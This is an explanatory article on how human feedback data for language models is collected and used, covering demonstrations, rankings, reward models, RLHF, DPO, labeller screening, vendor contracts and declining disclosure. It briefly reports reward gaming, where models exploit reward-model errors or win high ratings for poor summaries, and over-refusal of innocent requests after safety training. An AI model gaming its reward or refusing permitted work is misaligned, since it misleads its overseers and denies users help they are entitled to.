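# Written demonstrations and ranked model outputs: how human feedback data for language models is collected and what its quality depends on

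## What do labellers write and rank, and how does a model learn from it?

Developers use human feedback data to turn a raw language model into an assistant. The data comes in two main kinds. A *demonstration* is an answer that a person writes to a prompt as an example of what the model should do. A *comparison* is a person's judgement of which of two model-written answers is better; a person who puts several answers in order produces a *ranking*. Most of these people are paid for the work, and they are called labellers, annotators or raters. Models can also judge answers, which is called *AI feedback*. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other models.

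Developers use both kinds of data after *pretraining*, which makes up most of a model's training. A language model takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the string and runs the model again. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, which number in the billions, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web.

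That objective does not favour an answer over any other plausible continuation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reproduces two failures of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences" produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road." Both are plausible predictions, since a line that reads like an exercise often appears in a list of exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 continues a prompt as though it appeared on a random webpage.

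GPT-3 largely had the ability to answer before OpenAI trained it on human feedback to make the InstructGPT models. It already followed instructions better when the prompt included a few worked examples. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as unlocking what the model could already do, with less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

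### One prompt, two kinds of data

Take the moon-landing prompt again. A labeller who writes a demonstration for it might produce something like this invented example:

> In 1969, three astronauts flew to the Moon in a rocket. Two of them walked around on it in big white suits and picked up some rocks. Then they all flew home and splashed down in the sea.

To collect a ranking, the developer samples several answers to the same prompt from a model, and the labeller ranks them without writing anything. Output A below is GPT-3's actual answer, and the other three are made up.

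| Output | Text | Labeller's rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old. | 4 |
| B | In July 1969 the Apollo 11 lunar module completed a powered descent to the Sea of Tranquility. | 2 |
| C | People flew to the Moon in a rocket, walked on it and brought back some rocks to show everyone. | 1 |
| D | Astronauts flew to the Moon and planted a flag. Some of them still live there! | 3 |

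This order contains six comparisons: C beats B, D and A; B beats D and A; D beats A. Ranking K outputs yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so nine outputs yield 36, and the labeller has to read the prompt only once. For the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank between four and nine outputs at a time to speed up the work. However, six comparisons from one ranking provide less information than six independent ones. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, the model they trained on it overfitted (fitted the peculiarities of its training data) after a single pass, so they had to keep the comparisons from each prompt together in one training step.

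Another labeller could reasonably swap B and D, since B is true but useless to a six-year-old, while D has the right tone but is false. The ranking records only the order the labeller chose, not the reasons for it. It also doesn't show that the top answer is good. C ranked first here, but one of the four would have ranked first even if all of them had been wrong. Lambert makes the same point about preference data in general, where often all one can say for the chosen answer is that it is better than the alternatives shown.

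### Learning from a demonstration

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training of a model to reproduce demonstrations. The objective is the one from pretraining, next-token prediction, but the text is now a prompt followed by a labeller's answer. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of the answer. Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

SFT loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

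Here p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability that the model assigns to the labeller's second token, given the prompt and the labeller's first token, and the later terms follow the same pattern. Suppose the demonstration has "rocket" where the model gives that word a probability of 2%. The term for that word is −log 0.02, or 3.9 (using natural logarithms). Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability, and at 50% the term is down to 0.7. The whole sum is minus the log probability of the complete answer, so a lower loss means the model is more likely to produce the labeller's exact answer. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, so the model learns to respond to requests but isn't trained to write them.

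A single demonstration changes the model little, but thousands of them, spread over many tasks, move it from continuing prompts to answering them. Jurafsky and Martin stress that the model gets better at following instructions in general, beyond the tasks in the training set. But this loss treats every example as one to imitate, so it cannot use output D or the information that D is worse than C.

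### Learning a score from comparisons

The classic way to use comparisons is to train a second model, called a *reward model*. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score that predicts which answers labellers would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the SFT model by removing the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and training the rest to output the score.

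No labeller ever supplies such a number. Labellers supply choices, and the training therefore needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(labeller prefers first answer) = σ(r(first) − r(second)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the first answer scores 1 point more than the second, the predicted probability that it wins is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 1 / 1.37, which is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

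The loss for one comparison is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller actually made:

reward model loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores C one point above B and the labeller also preferred C, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller preferred B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pulls the two scores towards the opposite order. The strength of the pull equals the probability the model gave to the opposite of the labeller's choice, which is 0.27 when the labeller agrees with the model and 0.73 when the labeller disagrees. The model's confident mistakes therefore move its parameters most. For a ranking, Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs.

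The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves each prediction the same, so a score of 2.5 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons within prompts cannot establish whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another.

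The difference between two answers' scores doesn't show whether labellers disagree with each other or are each unsure. If 73 labellers out of 100 prefer C to B, the loss is lowest at a difference of about 1. The same is true if all 100 lean slightly towards C and each would choose it 73% of the time. The formula also implies that labellers almost never make errors when one answer is far better than the other, but in practice people still make careless mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a labeller responds at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the difference in scores. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model ["a useful approximation"], which seems about right.

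### Training the assistant

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The SFT model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in the early work) adjusts the SFT model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Labellers take no part in this stage. The method is efficient because a limited number of human judgements can shape the model's behaviour on any number of answers, but it is also vulnerable because no human has read those answers.

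The trouble is that the reward model has learned from a particular sort of answer, mostly the sort that the SFT model produces. On very different text its scores are extrapolations, and an algorithm that searches for high scores will find the places where they are wrongly high. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, point out that a model which trains on a score for positive sentiment, with no other restraint, ends up writing incoherent text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

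reward = r(x, y) − β · log[p(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x)]

Here p is the probability of answer y under the model in training, and p_SFT is its probability under the SFT model. The logarithm, averaged over the model's answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant β sets how strongly drift from the SFT model is penalised. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model has 0.23 subtracted from its score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) write that the penalty also discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

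RLHF is laborious, with several models in memory and constant sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They start from the penalised reward above, for which mathematicians can write down the ideal solution. The best possible model gives each answer its SFT probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, the same equation expresses the reward through the probabilities: r equals β · log(p / p_SFT) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two answers in a comparison share their prompt, so that term cancels in the difference, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the assistant itself:

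DPO loss = −log σ(β · log[p(preferred) / p_SFT(preferred)] − β · log[p(rejected) / p_SFT(rejected)])

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses this loss to train the model directly on the comparisons. It is the best-known of the *direct alignment* methods, which do without a separate reward model. *Preference fine-tuning* covers both these methods and RLHF. With β at 0.1, the preferred answer counts as 1 point better in the loss once it has become about 148 times as probable as before and the rejected answer about 1/148 as probable. In an answer of 100 tokens, a 148-fold rise takes an increase of only about 5% in the probability of each token.

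In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO. Both methods can start from the same comparisons, so the choice between them matters less to the labeller than to the engineer. DPO in its original form uses only a fixed set of comparisons, whereas RLHF keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score. With either method, a mislabelled pair can push the model towards the worse answer.

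### Where the method came from

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. With about an hour of this feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, using labellers who picked the best of four continuations or summaries. Stiennon and colleagues focused on summaries and supervised their labellers much more closely. Labellers preferred the resulting model's summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method with InstructGPT from a single task to the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for about 33,000.

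## How is the data collected?

To collect human feedback, a developer has to gather prompts, find labellers, tell them what a good answer is, give them an interface to work in and check their work. Choices at every step affect what the data contains. InstructGPT is still the best-documented case, because Ouyang and colleagues published their screening criteria, instructions and screenshots of their interface.

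### Where the prompts come from

OpenAI needed prompts that read like instructions, but customers rarely sent such prompts to GPT-3, so labellers wrote the first ones themselves. For some, they made up a task. Others were "few-shot" prompts, in which an instruction comes with several worked examples. They based the rest on the uses that customers had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. To protect the applicants' anonymity, a separate labeller first rewrote these descriptions as vague, general tasks.

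OpenAI trained a first InstructGPT model on the labellers' answers to these prompts and released it in beta in early 2021. From then on, most prompts came from customers who tried the model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting. These customers saw an alert that OpenAI might train future models on what they typed. The team did not use prompts from customers' finished products, where informed consent was harder to get. It dropped prompts that shared a long opening, took no more than about 200 from any one organisation, and filtered personal information out of the training set. It also assigned each organisation's prompts to either training or testing, so the test prompts came from customers whose requests had not been used in training.

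| Training data | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts written by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 |

The columns show only who wrote the prompts. Labellers wrote all the demonstrations and did all the ranking. Customers' requests made up 80% of the prompts for ranking but only 11% of those for demonstrations.

The total of about 13,000 demonstrations also overstates how much the labellers wrote. Suppose a labeller writes the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet", along with five tweets and five one-word answers. A program can turn this into five demonstrations, each of which shows the instruction and four solved tweets and asks for the answer to the fifth. Ouyang and colleagues built many of their early items this way, so the labeller-written prompts tend to be long, because they contain worked examples, and the answers short.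 The median length is 324 tokens for these prompts and 18 for their answers, compared with 39 for answers to customers' prompts.

### Hiring and screening

OpenAI found its contractors on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through Scale AI, a *data vendor*. Data vendors recruit and manage labellers and sell their work to model developers. The InstructGPT team chose among the candidates on four criteria:

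1. Candidates flagged prompts and outputs that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were violent or political. The researchers measured how often these flags matched their own.
2. Candidates ranked several outputs for customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
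4. Candidates said for which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. For legal reasons OpenAI could not hire by demographic group, so it used this question to put together a team that covered many groups between them.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on comparisons, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The fourth criterion has no right answer, and the team used its judgement to make the final choice.

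Two of the four screening criteria measure agreement with the researchers, so a candidate with different but defensible preferences would tend to fail. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models follow the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves. It is hard to tell what benefit the screening had. The team later hired a second group from the same vendors without any test, and its members agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened labellers did.

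Meta set a harder entrance exam for Llama 2, its 2023 family of models. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes four tests. The first lasted 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and candidates needed at least 90% on its first part to continue. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers and had to match the team's preferences on at least 27 of 31 questions (87%). In the fourth, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, and Meta's staff graded the answers by hand.

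For a 2022 project that preceded its first Claude model, Anthropic mainly used workers in the United States from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and picked the most prolific. It did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of quality, hoping that a varied crowd would judge well as a whole. These details come from Chalkidis (2025), *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers have published about such procedures.

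### Instructions

Before writing instructions for their summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labellers to do the same and discussed the disagreements. They then drafted a guide for a larger group of labellers. The guide lists six qualities of a summary, starting with the most important, how well it captures the essence of the post, followed by clarity, accuracy, purpose, brevity and style. It gives no formula for weighing one quality against another, but says that labellers will learn to do so through practice and feedback.

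The instructions for InstructGPT's labellers changed during the project, partly because some were confusing. Early on, labellers had to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". The team dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how somebody might use the text, and replaced it with more specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contains violent content or denigrates a protected group.

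The order of priorities also changed. Labellers producing the training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If a user asked for something dangerous, an output that complied would tend to rank above one that declined under the training instructions, and below it under the evaluation instructions. Ouyang and colleagues write that the evaluation order reflects what they really care about. They did not use it in training because a model that learns to refuse may also start refusing innocent requests, and because different applications call for different refusals. The headline results for InstructGPT therefore come from judges who applied a different standard from the one used for its training data.

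The evaluation instructions include an exception under which a labeller should prefer the more helpful output if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, labellers should choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

Other developers handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness differently. Meta told the people who wrote demonstrations for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first. Anthropic's 2022 team mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, according to Chalkidis, and collected data on the two separately. Comparisons from different projects can therefore reflect different criteria, even when labellers recorded their choices in the same way.

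### The interface and the answer formats

Labellers on the InstructGPT project saw each output on its own page, where they rated its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered the yes-or-no questions. On the last page they dragged all the outputs into order from best to worst, and could mark outputs of similar quality as ties. They could also skip a prompt if its meaning was too unclear.

Stiennon and colleagues built their own website, where labellers read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean before seeing the original post. They then read the post and compared it with their interpretation. This unusual step exposed ambiguities that labellers would otherwise have missed, because a vague summary looks clear to someone who already knows the story.

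The formats in common use differ in how much they record and how much of it survives into training:

| Format | What the labeller records | What training usually takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Which of two outputs is better | One comparison |
| Pair with strength | Also how much better it is, or how sure the labeller is | One comparison, sometimes with a weight or margin |
| Ranking | An order of several outputs, possibly with ties | Every comparison in the order except the ties |
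| Absolute rating | A score for one output on its own | Often nothing directly, though a developer can build pairs from the scores |
| Edited answer | An improved version of the better output | Comparisons that place the edited version first |

Ranking several outputs per prompt saves reading time, but Touvron and colleagues chose pairs for Llama 2 because they wanted as many different prompts as possible. Ranking nine outputs for a single prompt produces thirty-six comparisons, while comparing two outputs per prompt produces the same number from thirty-six prompts.

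A bare choice hides the difference between a clear win and a near tie, so many developers also ask for strength. The Llama 2 labellers had to choose one answer and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Touvron and colleagues used the extra information in training by putting a margin m into the reward model's loss:

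loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, the reward model has to score the preferred answer 2 points higher to reach the loss that a 1-point lead would give without a margin, so it learns to put a wider gap between the scores of clearly different answers. The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference.

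The strength labels are informative. On held-out comparisons about helpfulness, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the labeller's choice 81% of the time when the labeller had marked the chosen response "significantly better", 68% for "better", 61% for "slightly better" and 55% for the weakest label. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Labellers may have chosen almost at random in that last group, or the differences may have been too subtle for the model to learn.

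Other projects recorded how strong each preference was but then discarded most of that information. Anthropic's early scale had eight points, an even number, so raters could not choose a tie. Its researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally strong. Stiennon and colleagues recorded confidence on a nine-point scale but trained their reward model only on which output the rater chose.

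Absolute ratings can show that every output for a prompt is bad, which comparisons cannot. However, they need firmer definitions, because labellers cannot tell from the outputs alone what a 4 means. For their seven-point ratings of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues described what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant for each quality, and they capped the accuracy score at 5 for any summary with even a small unsupported statement. Developers can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated output for a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, as the UltraFeedback team did.

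Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, recommend collecting feedback in several formats together. They argue that a choice between two answers tends to favour the more assertive one and hides finer differences, which ratings preserve better. Their position paper has no experiments of its own, but it cites work in which mixed feedback beat any single format.

Editing a model's output falls between comparing outputs and writing a demonstration. For Llama 3, labellers could rewrite the output they had just chosen, or tell the model what to improve and let it try again. Some prompts therefore have three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. Editing lets labellers correct a mistake that all the available outputs share without writing a whole answer from scratch.

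In Anthropic's interface, the labeller chatted with the model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and continued with the better one. The same person therefore wrote the prompts and judged the replies. Lambert says it is an open question whether different people should do these two jobs, and credits the question to John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper. A judge who has just stated an opinion may favour the reply that agrees with it. But separating the roles is hardly practical in a live conversation, which cannot continue until somebody picks a reply. Lambert adds that the effect of small changes to an interface is not well studied. For example, people may think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast.

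Companies now collect similar feedback from ordinary users of their products, through thumbs-up buttons or an occasional choice between two replies. Depending on the product, the company may train on this feedback or use it only to compare its models.

### Checking the work

Stiennon and colleagues were strict about quality because the model in the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues had learned to write summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon's team switched to collecting comparisons in large batches, retrained the models between batches, and kept in close touch with the labellers.

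New labellers first completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they learned straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the people who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers' choices. After that, most comparisons went to only one labeller, but 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could measure how often labellers agreed and show them the cases where they had differed. Labellers could argue about hard cases in a chat room, during office hours and on occasional video calls. The team fired the lowest performers and kept the good ones for the whole project.

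The researchers also kept doing some of the comparisons themselves, which let them calibrate each labeller's use of the confidence scale, since one person's "fairly sure" may be as reliable as another's "certain". For each labeller, they found the confidence level above which they could expect that person's choices to match their own 80% of the time. They used only the choices above that level to decide which reward model was best.

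Over months of work, labellers can gradually change what they look for without noticing. To make such drift detectable, most batches also included the same kind of comparison, between a summary from the supervised model and the human-written one from the dataset. If labellers began to favour one side more often than before, their standards had probably changed. The rate at which they favoured each side stayed roughly constant. This check takes little extra work, but it would miss a change in standards that affected both kinds of summary equally.

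The routine as a whole seems to have worked, since labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say which steps mattered. Cleaning the data afterwards mostly did not help. Low-confidence choices improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them still helped, and leaving out the labellers with poorer agreement brought no improvement. Even doubtful labels apparently contain some useful information once a team has trained its labellers and dismissed the weakest.

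Developers can check demonstrations by reading them. At Meta, a team of content managers read the Llama 2 demonstrations and approved only those that fitted the conversation so far, followed the prompt's instructions, had no writing errors and broke no safety rule. The managers could fix small faults of grammar, structure or style themselves, so some approved answers are the work of two people. They sent back anything worse with written feedback. The checks were useful because data from different vendors and platforms led to markedly different model performance.

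### Llama 2's weekly batches

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 at 27,540 and put more effort into comparisons, gathering about 1.4 million. For each comparison, a labeller wrote a prompt and chose between two answers. To make the answers differ, Meta drew them from two variants of the model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. The comparisons averaged nearly four turns of conversation.

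Touvron and colleagues treated helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines and a reward model for each. Instructions for making a bomb may be helpful to the person who asked for them but unsafe, and a labeller cannot easily record both judgements in a single choice. For safety, labellers wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and also marked whether each answer was safe. In 47% of the safety pairs both answers were safe, in 35% both were unsafe, and in 18% only the preferred answer was safe. Touvron and colleagues excluded every pair in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. They justified this by their belief that people will also prefer safer answers, but it removed the comparisons in which labellers did not.

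Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches. As they accumulated, Meta trained better reward models and used them to train five successive versions of the assistant with RLHF. Each version's outputs differed in style from those of the last, and a reward model trained only on the old style can quickly lose accuracy on the new one. Before each round of training, Meta therefore collected new comparisons between outputs of the latest version.

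Developers call preference data *on-policy* when it compares outputs of the model they are training or a closely related one. This is a loose use of a term from reinforcement learning, where the "policy" is the model in training. The need for on-policy data largely determines when developers collect comparisons. They can't buy them all at once, because the model whose outputs they most need people to judge doesn't exist yet.

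### Buying from a vendor

Most developers pay vendors to collect this data, and little about the trade is public. The 2026 version of Lambert's textbook describes it unusually frankly. This is one practitioner's account and gives few numbers, but it explains much about why the data turns out as it does.

The buyer first has to find a vendor, and good vendors have more customers than they can serve. They favour large budgets and famous names, so a newcomer may have to wait, though vendors often discount the first batches to attract new customers. The buyer and vendor then agree on a schedule and on instructions, which are long documents covering many corner cases. For labellers in high demand, such as those who can judge mathematics or code, the buyer must commit weeks ahead. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer from publishing what it makes with the data. Lambert writes that some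 vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

His example contract runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000, which he considers small. The vendor delivers a batch every week. In the first weeks, the buyer calibrates the work by inspecting the batches, finding where labellers have misread the instructions, and asking for changes. The buyer discards a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

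The plan depends on the buyer as much as on the labellers. To tell the vendor what is wrong with a batch, the buyer has to train on it and evaluate the result within days, which requires working training code and good tests before the first delivery. A team without these gives poor feedback and may spend the final weeks paying for comparisons between outputs of a model it doesn't trust. Delaying the contract is also hard, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead. Lambert thinks buyers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that no final model used.

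Demonstrations can be collected with less urgency than comparisons. Developers train on them right after pretraining, and because people write the answers, they do not become outdated when the model changes. Lambert writes that, apart from comparisons, developers now use people mainly to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

### How much developers disclose

Nearly all the detail above comes from projects between 2020 and 2023. Chalkidis examined the public documents for six families of models, up to August 2025, with ten questions in mind, and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). One of the questions was how the developer hired, selected and prepared its labellers. The answers shrink with each generation:

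| Model family | Fullest account of hiring and preparing labellers | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | InstructGPT paper, 2022 | Nothing from GPT-4 onwards |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2022 project | A statement that "data work platforms" engage and manage the workers |
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 2 paper, 2023 | Nothing comparable for Llama 3 or 4 |
| Gemini (Google) | General remarks on diversity and good practice | Nothing further |
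| Gemma (Google), Qwen (Alibaba) | None | None |

Xu and colleagues cite this survey for the claim that major developers virtually stopped reporting on labellers' backgrounds and training after 2022. Reporting did decline, but the date is a little early, since Meta described its four entrance tests in July 2023. In the survey, Chalkidis misreads the InstructGPT paper's figures for customers' prompts as showing that customers supplied comparisons, and wonders how they managed without guidelines. The customers wrote only the prompts. Neither mistake affects the main finding, which readers can check by searching a recent model's documentation for "labeller" or its synonyms.

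Chalkidis considers commercial secrecy as an explanation but gives more weight to three others: developers now write mostly about reasoning and other new abilities, they may have nothing new to say about human feedback, and they rely more on AI feedback. These reasons would explain the shorter descriptions, but they explain less well why developers don't say who does the work, which Chalkidis himself calls labour obfuscation. Journalists have reported that such work is outsourced around the world, much of it to poorer countries.

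*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Three of the indicators concern human-made data: where it comes from, what instructions the labellers receive, and how the developer pays and protects them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Changes in the companies and indicators included make the two years hard to compare and may explain part of the fall. But most of the companies scored in both years went down, Amazon by 2 points and Mistral by 37. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share no information about the data behind their models.

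Public datasets only partly make up for this. Of the projects in Chalkidis' survey, only Anthropic's from 2022 published its comparisons, about 160,000 in total. The largest recent releases of human preference data are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA first published average scores and later added the individual labellers' ratings, which let outsiders see where labellers disagreed. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Because human data is expensive and there are few public examples to follow, many teams new to RLHF skip it and use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model.

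## What does a demonstration teach, and what does a ranking add?

A demonstration is a dense signal because it supplies every word of an answer. In the earlier example, the model gave the word "rocket" a probability of 2%, so that word alone carries log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, of information (one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers). A labeller conveys less than that by ranking four whole outputs.

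But most of the 5.6 bits are about wording. The labeller could as easily have written "spaceship", and SFT would then have pushed the model towards "spaceship". Stiennon and colleagues point out that the SFT loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. They add that SFT raises the probability of every demonstration, including the bad ones, and that it trains the model only on continuing the labeller's words, whereas in use the model continues its own. Once the model has written something that no labeller would have written, it has had little training in how to continue.

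A comparison of two outputs gives at most one bit of information, but that bit is about quality. Much of the case for paying people to rank is that the model writes the outputs, so labellers can compare them without being able to write either one themselves.

### Judging and writing

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert writes that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. He calls this a core intuition behind preference data. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he adds that models can sometimes pick up on cues about which answer is better even when they cannot write a good one. He offers no experiment for either claim.

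Touvron and colleagues argue that a model that learns from demonstrations can write no better than the most skilled labellers. But people can usefully judge a pair of answers that they could not have written, much as somebody who cannot paint can criticise a painting.

Rankings can teach a model to give better answers than its labellers could write, because the labellers only have to select those answers. Suppose one in 20 of the model's answers is already this good. If a labeller ranks nine outputs per prompt, 37% of the rankings will include at least one such answer. The labeller puts it first, the reward model learns to score answers like it highly, and reinforcement learning makes them more common.

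Meta's main training method for Llama 2, *rejection sampling*, makes the selection explicit. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and the developer fine-tunes it on the one the reward model scores highest. The labellers' comparisons, applied through the reward model, in effect produce a set of demonstrations. Meta used only this method for the first few versions of the assistant and added PPO later. It sampled answers only from its largest model and trained the smaller ones on the best of them.

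A model trained on demonstrations can do better than the typical example it imitates. Early in the work on safety, when Llama 2 had learned only from demonstrations, its safe answers were often more detailed than what the average labeller wrote. This is consistent with the cap Touvron and colleagues describe, which concerns the best labellers. Perhaps the more important difference between demonstrations and rankings is how they handle bad work. Even proficient labellers vary a lot in how they write, and SFT teaches the model the whole range, including the careless answers, whereas a reward model soon learns to give careless answers low scores.

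Judging an answer should be easier than writing one when good answers are hard to produce but easy to recognize. For example, a labeller who has read a long post can compare two summaries of it in less time than it takes to write a good one. Stiennon and colleagues expect comparisons to be most useful for tasks where a good demonstration takes a lot of skill or time.

The advantage disappears for short answers. A labeller who can judge whether a tweet has been correctly labelled positive or negative can also type the right label. Such tasks were a minority of what OpenAI's customers wanted in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues classed about 18% of their prompts as classification or question answering, and about 57% as open-ended writing or brainstorming.

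Ranking answers should be little easier than writing them when both take the same knowledge. If two accounts of an obscure battle give different dates, a labeller who doesn't know the date has to look it up, which is most of the work of writing the account. A long proof or a large program may take an expert hours to check. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip outputs they lacked the expertise to evaluate, which keeps some bad labels out of the data but leaves the model without feedback on those prompts. A labeller who ranks the outputs anyway may pick the more persuasive answer.

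Ranking also depends on the model producing some good answers. If only one answer in 1,000 is good, fewer than 1% of nine-output rankings contain one, and the rest teach the model only which bad answers are less bad. A single demonstration can give the model a good answer immediately. This is one reason training usually starts with demonstrations, which improve the model until its better attempts are worth ranking.

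### How much information is in a ranking?

A labeller who ranks four outputs chooses one of 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. It yields six pairwise comparisons, which could carry six bits if they were independent. They carry less because some comparisons determine others. If C beats B and B beats D, then C must beat D, so the third comparison adds no information. Six independent choices could come out in 64 ways, but 40 of these contain a loop, such as C beating B, B beating D and D beating C, and therefore don't correspond to any order.

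The gap widens as the ranking gets longer:

| Outputs ranked | Comparisons | Possible orders | Most bits | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 9.5 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 0.51 |

A ranking of nine outputs yields six times as many comparisons as a ranking of four, but only about four times as much information. These amounts of information are maximums, which a ranking reaches only if every order was equally likely beforehand. When one output is clearly bad, as GPT-3's reply about gravity was, a developer learns almost nothing from seeing it ranked last. The amounts also assume there are no ties. InstructGPT's labellers could mark ties, which raises the maximums to 6.2 bits for four outputs and 22.8 for nine, but the team dropped tied pairs before training.

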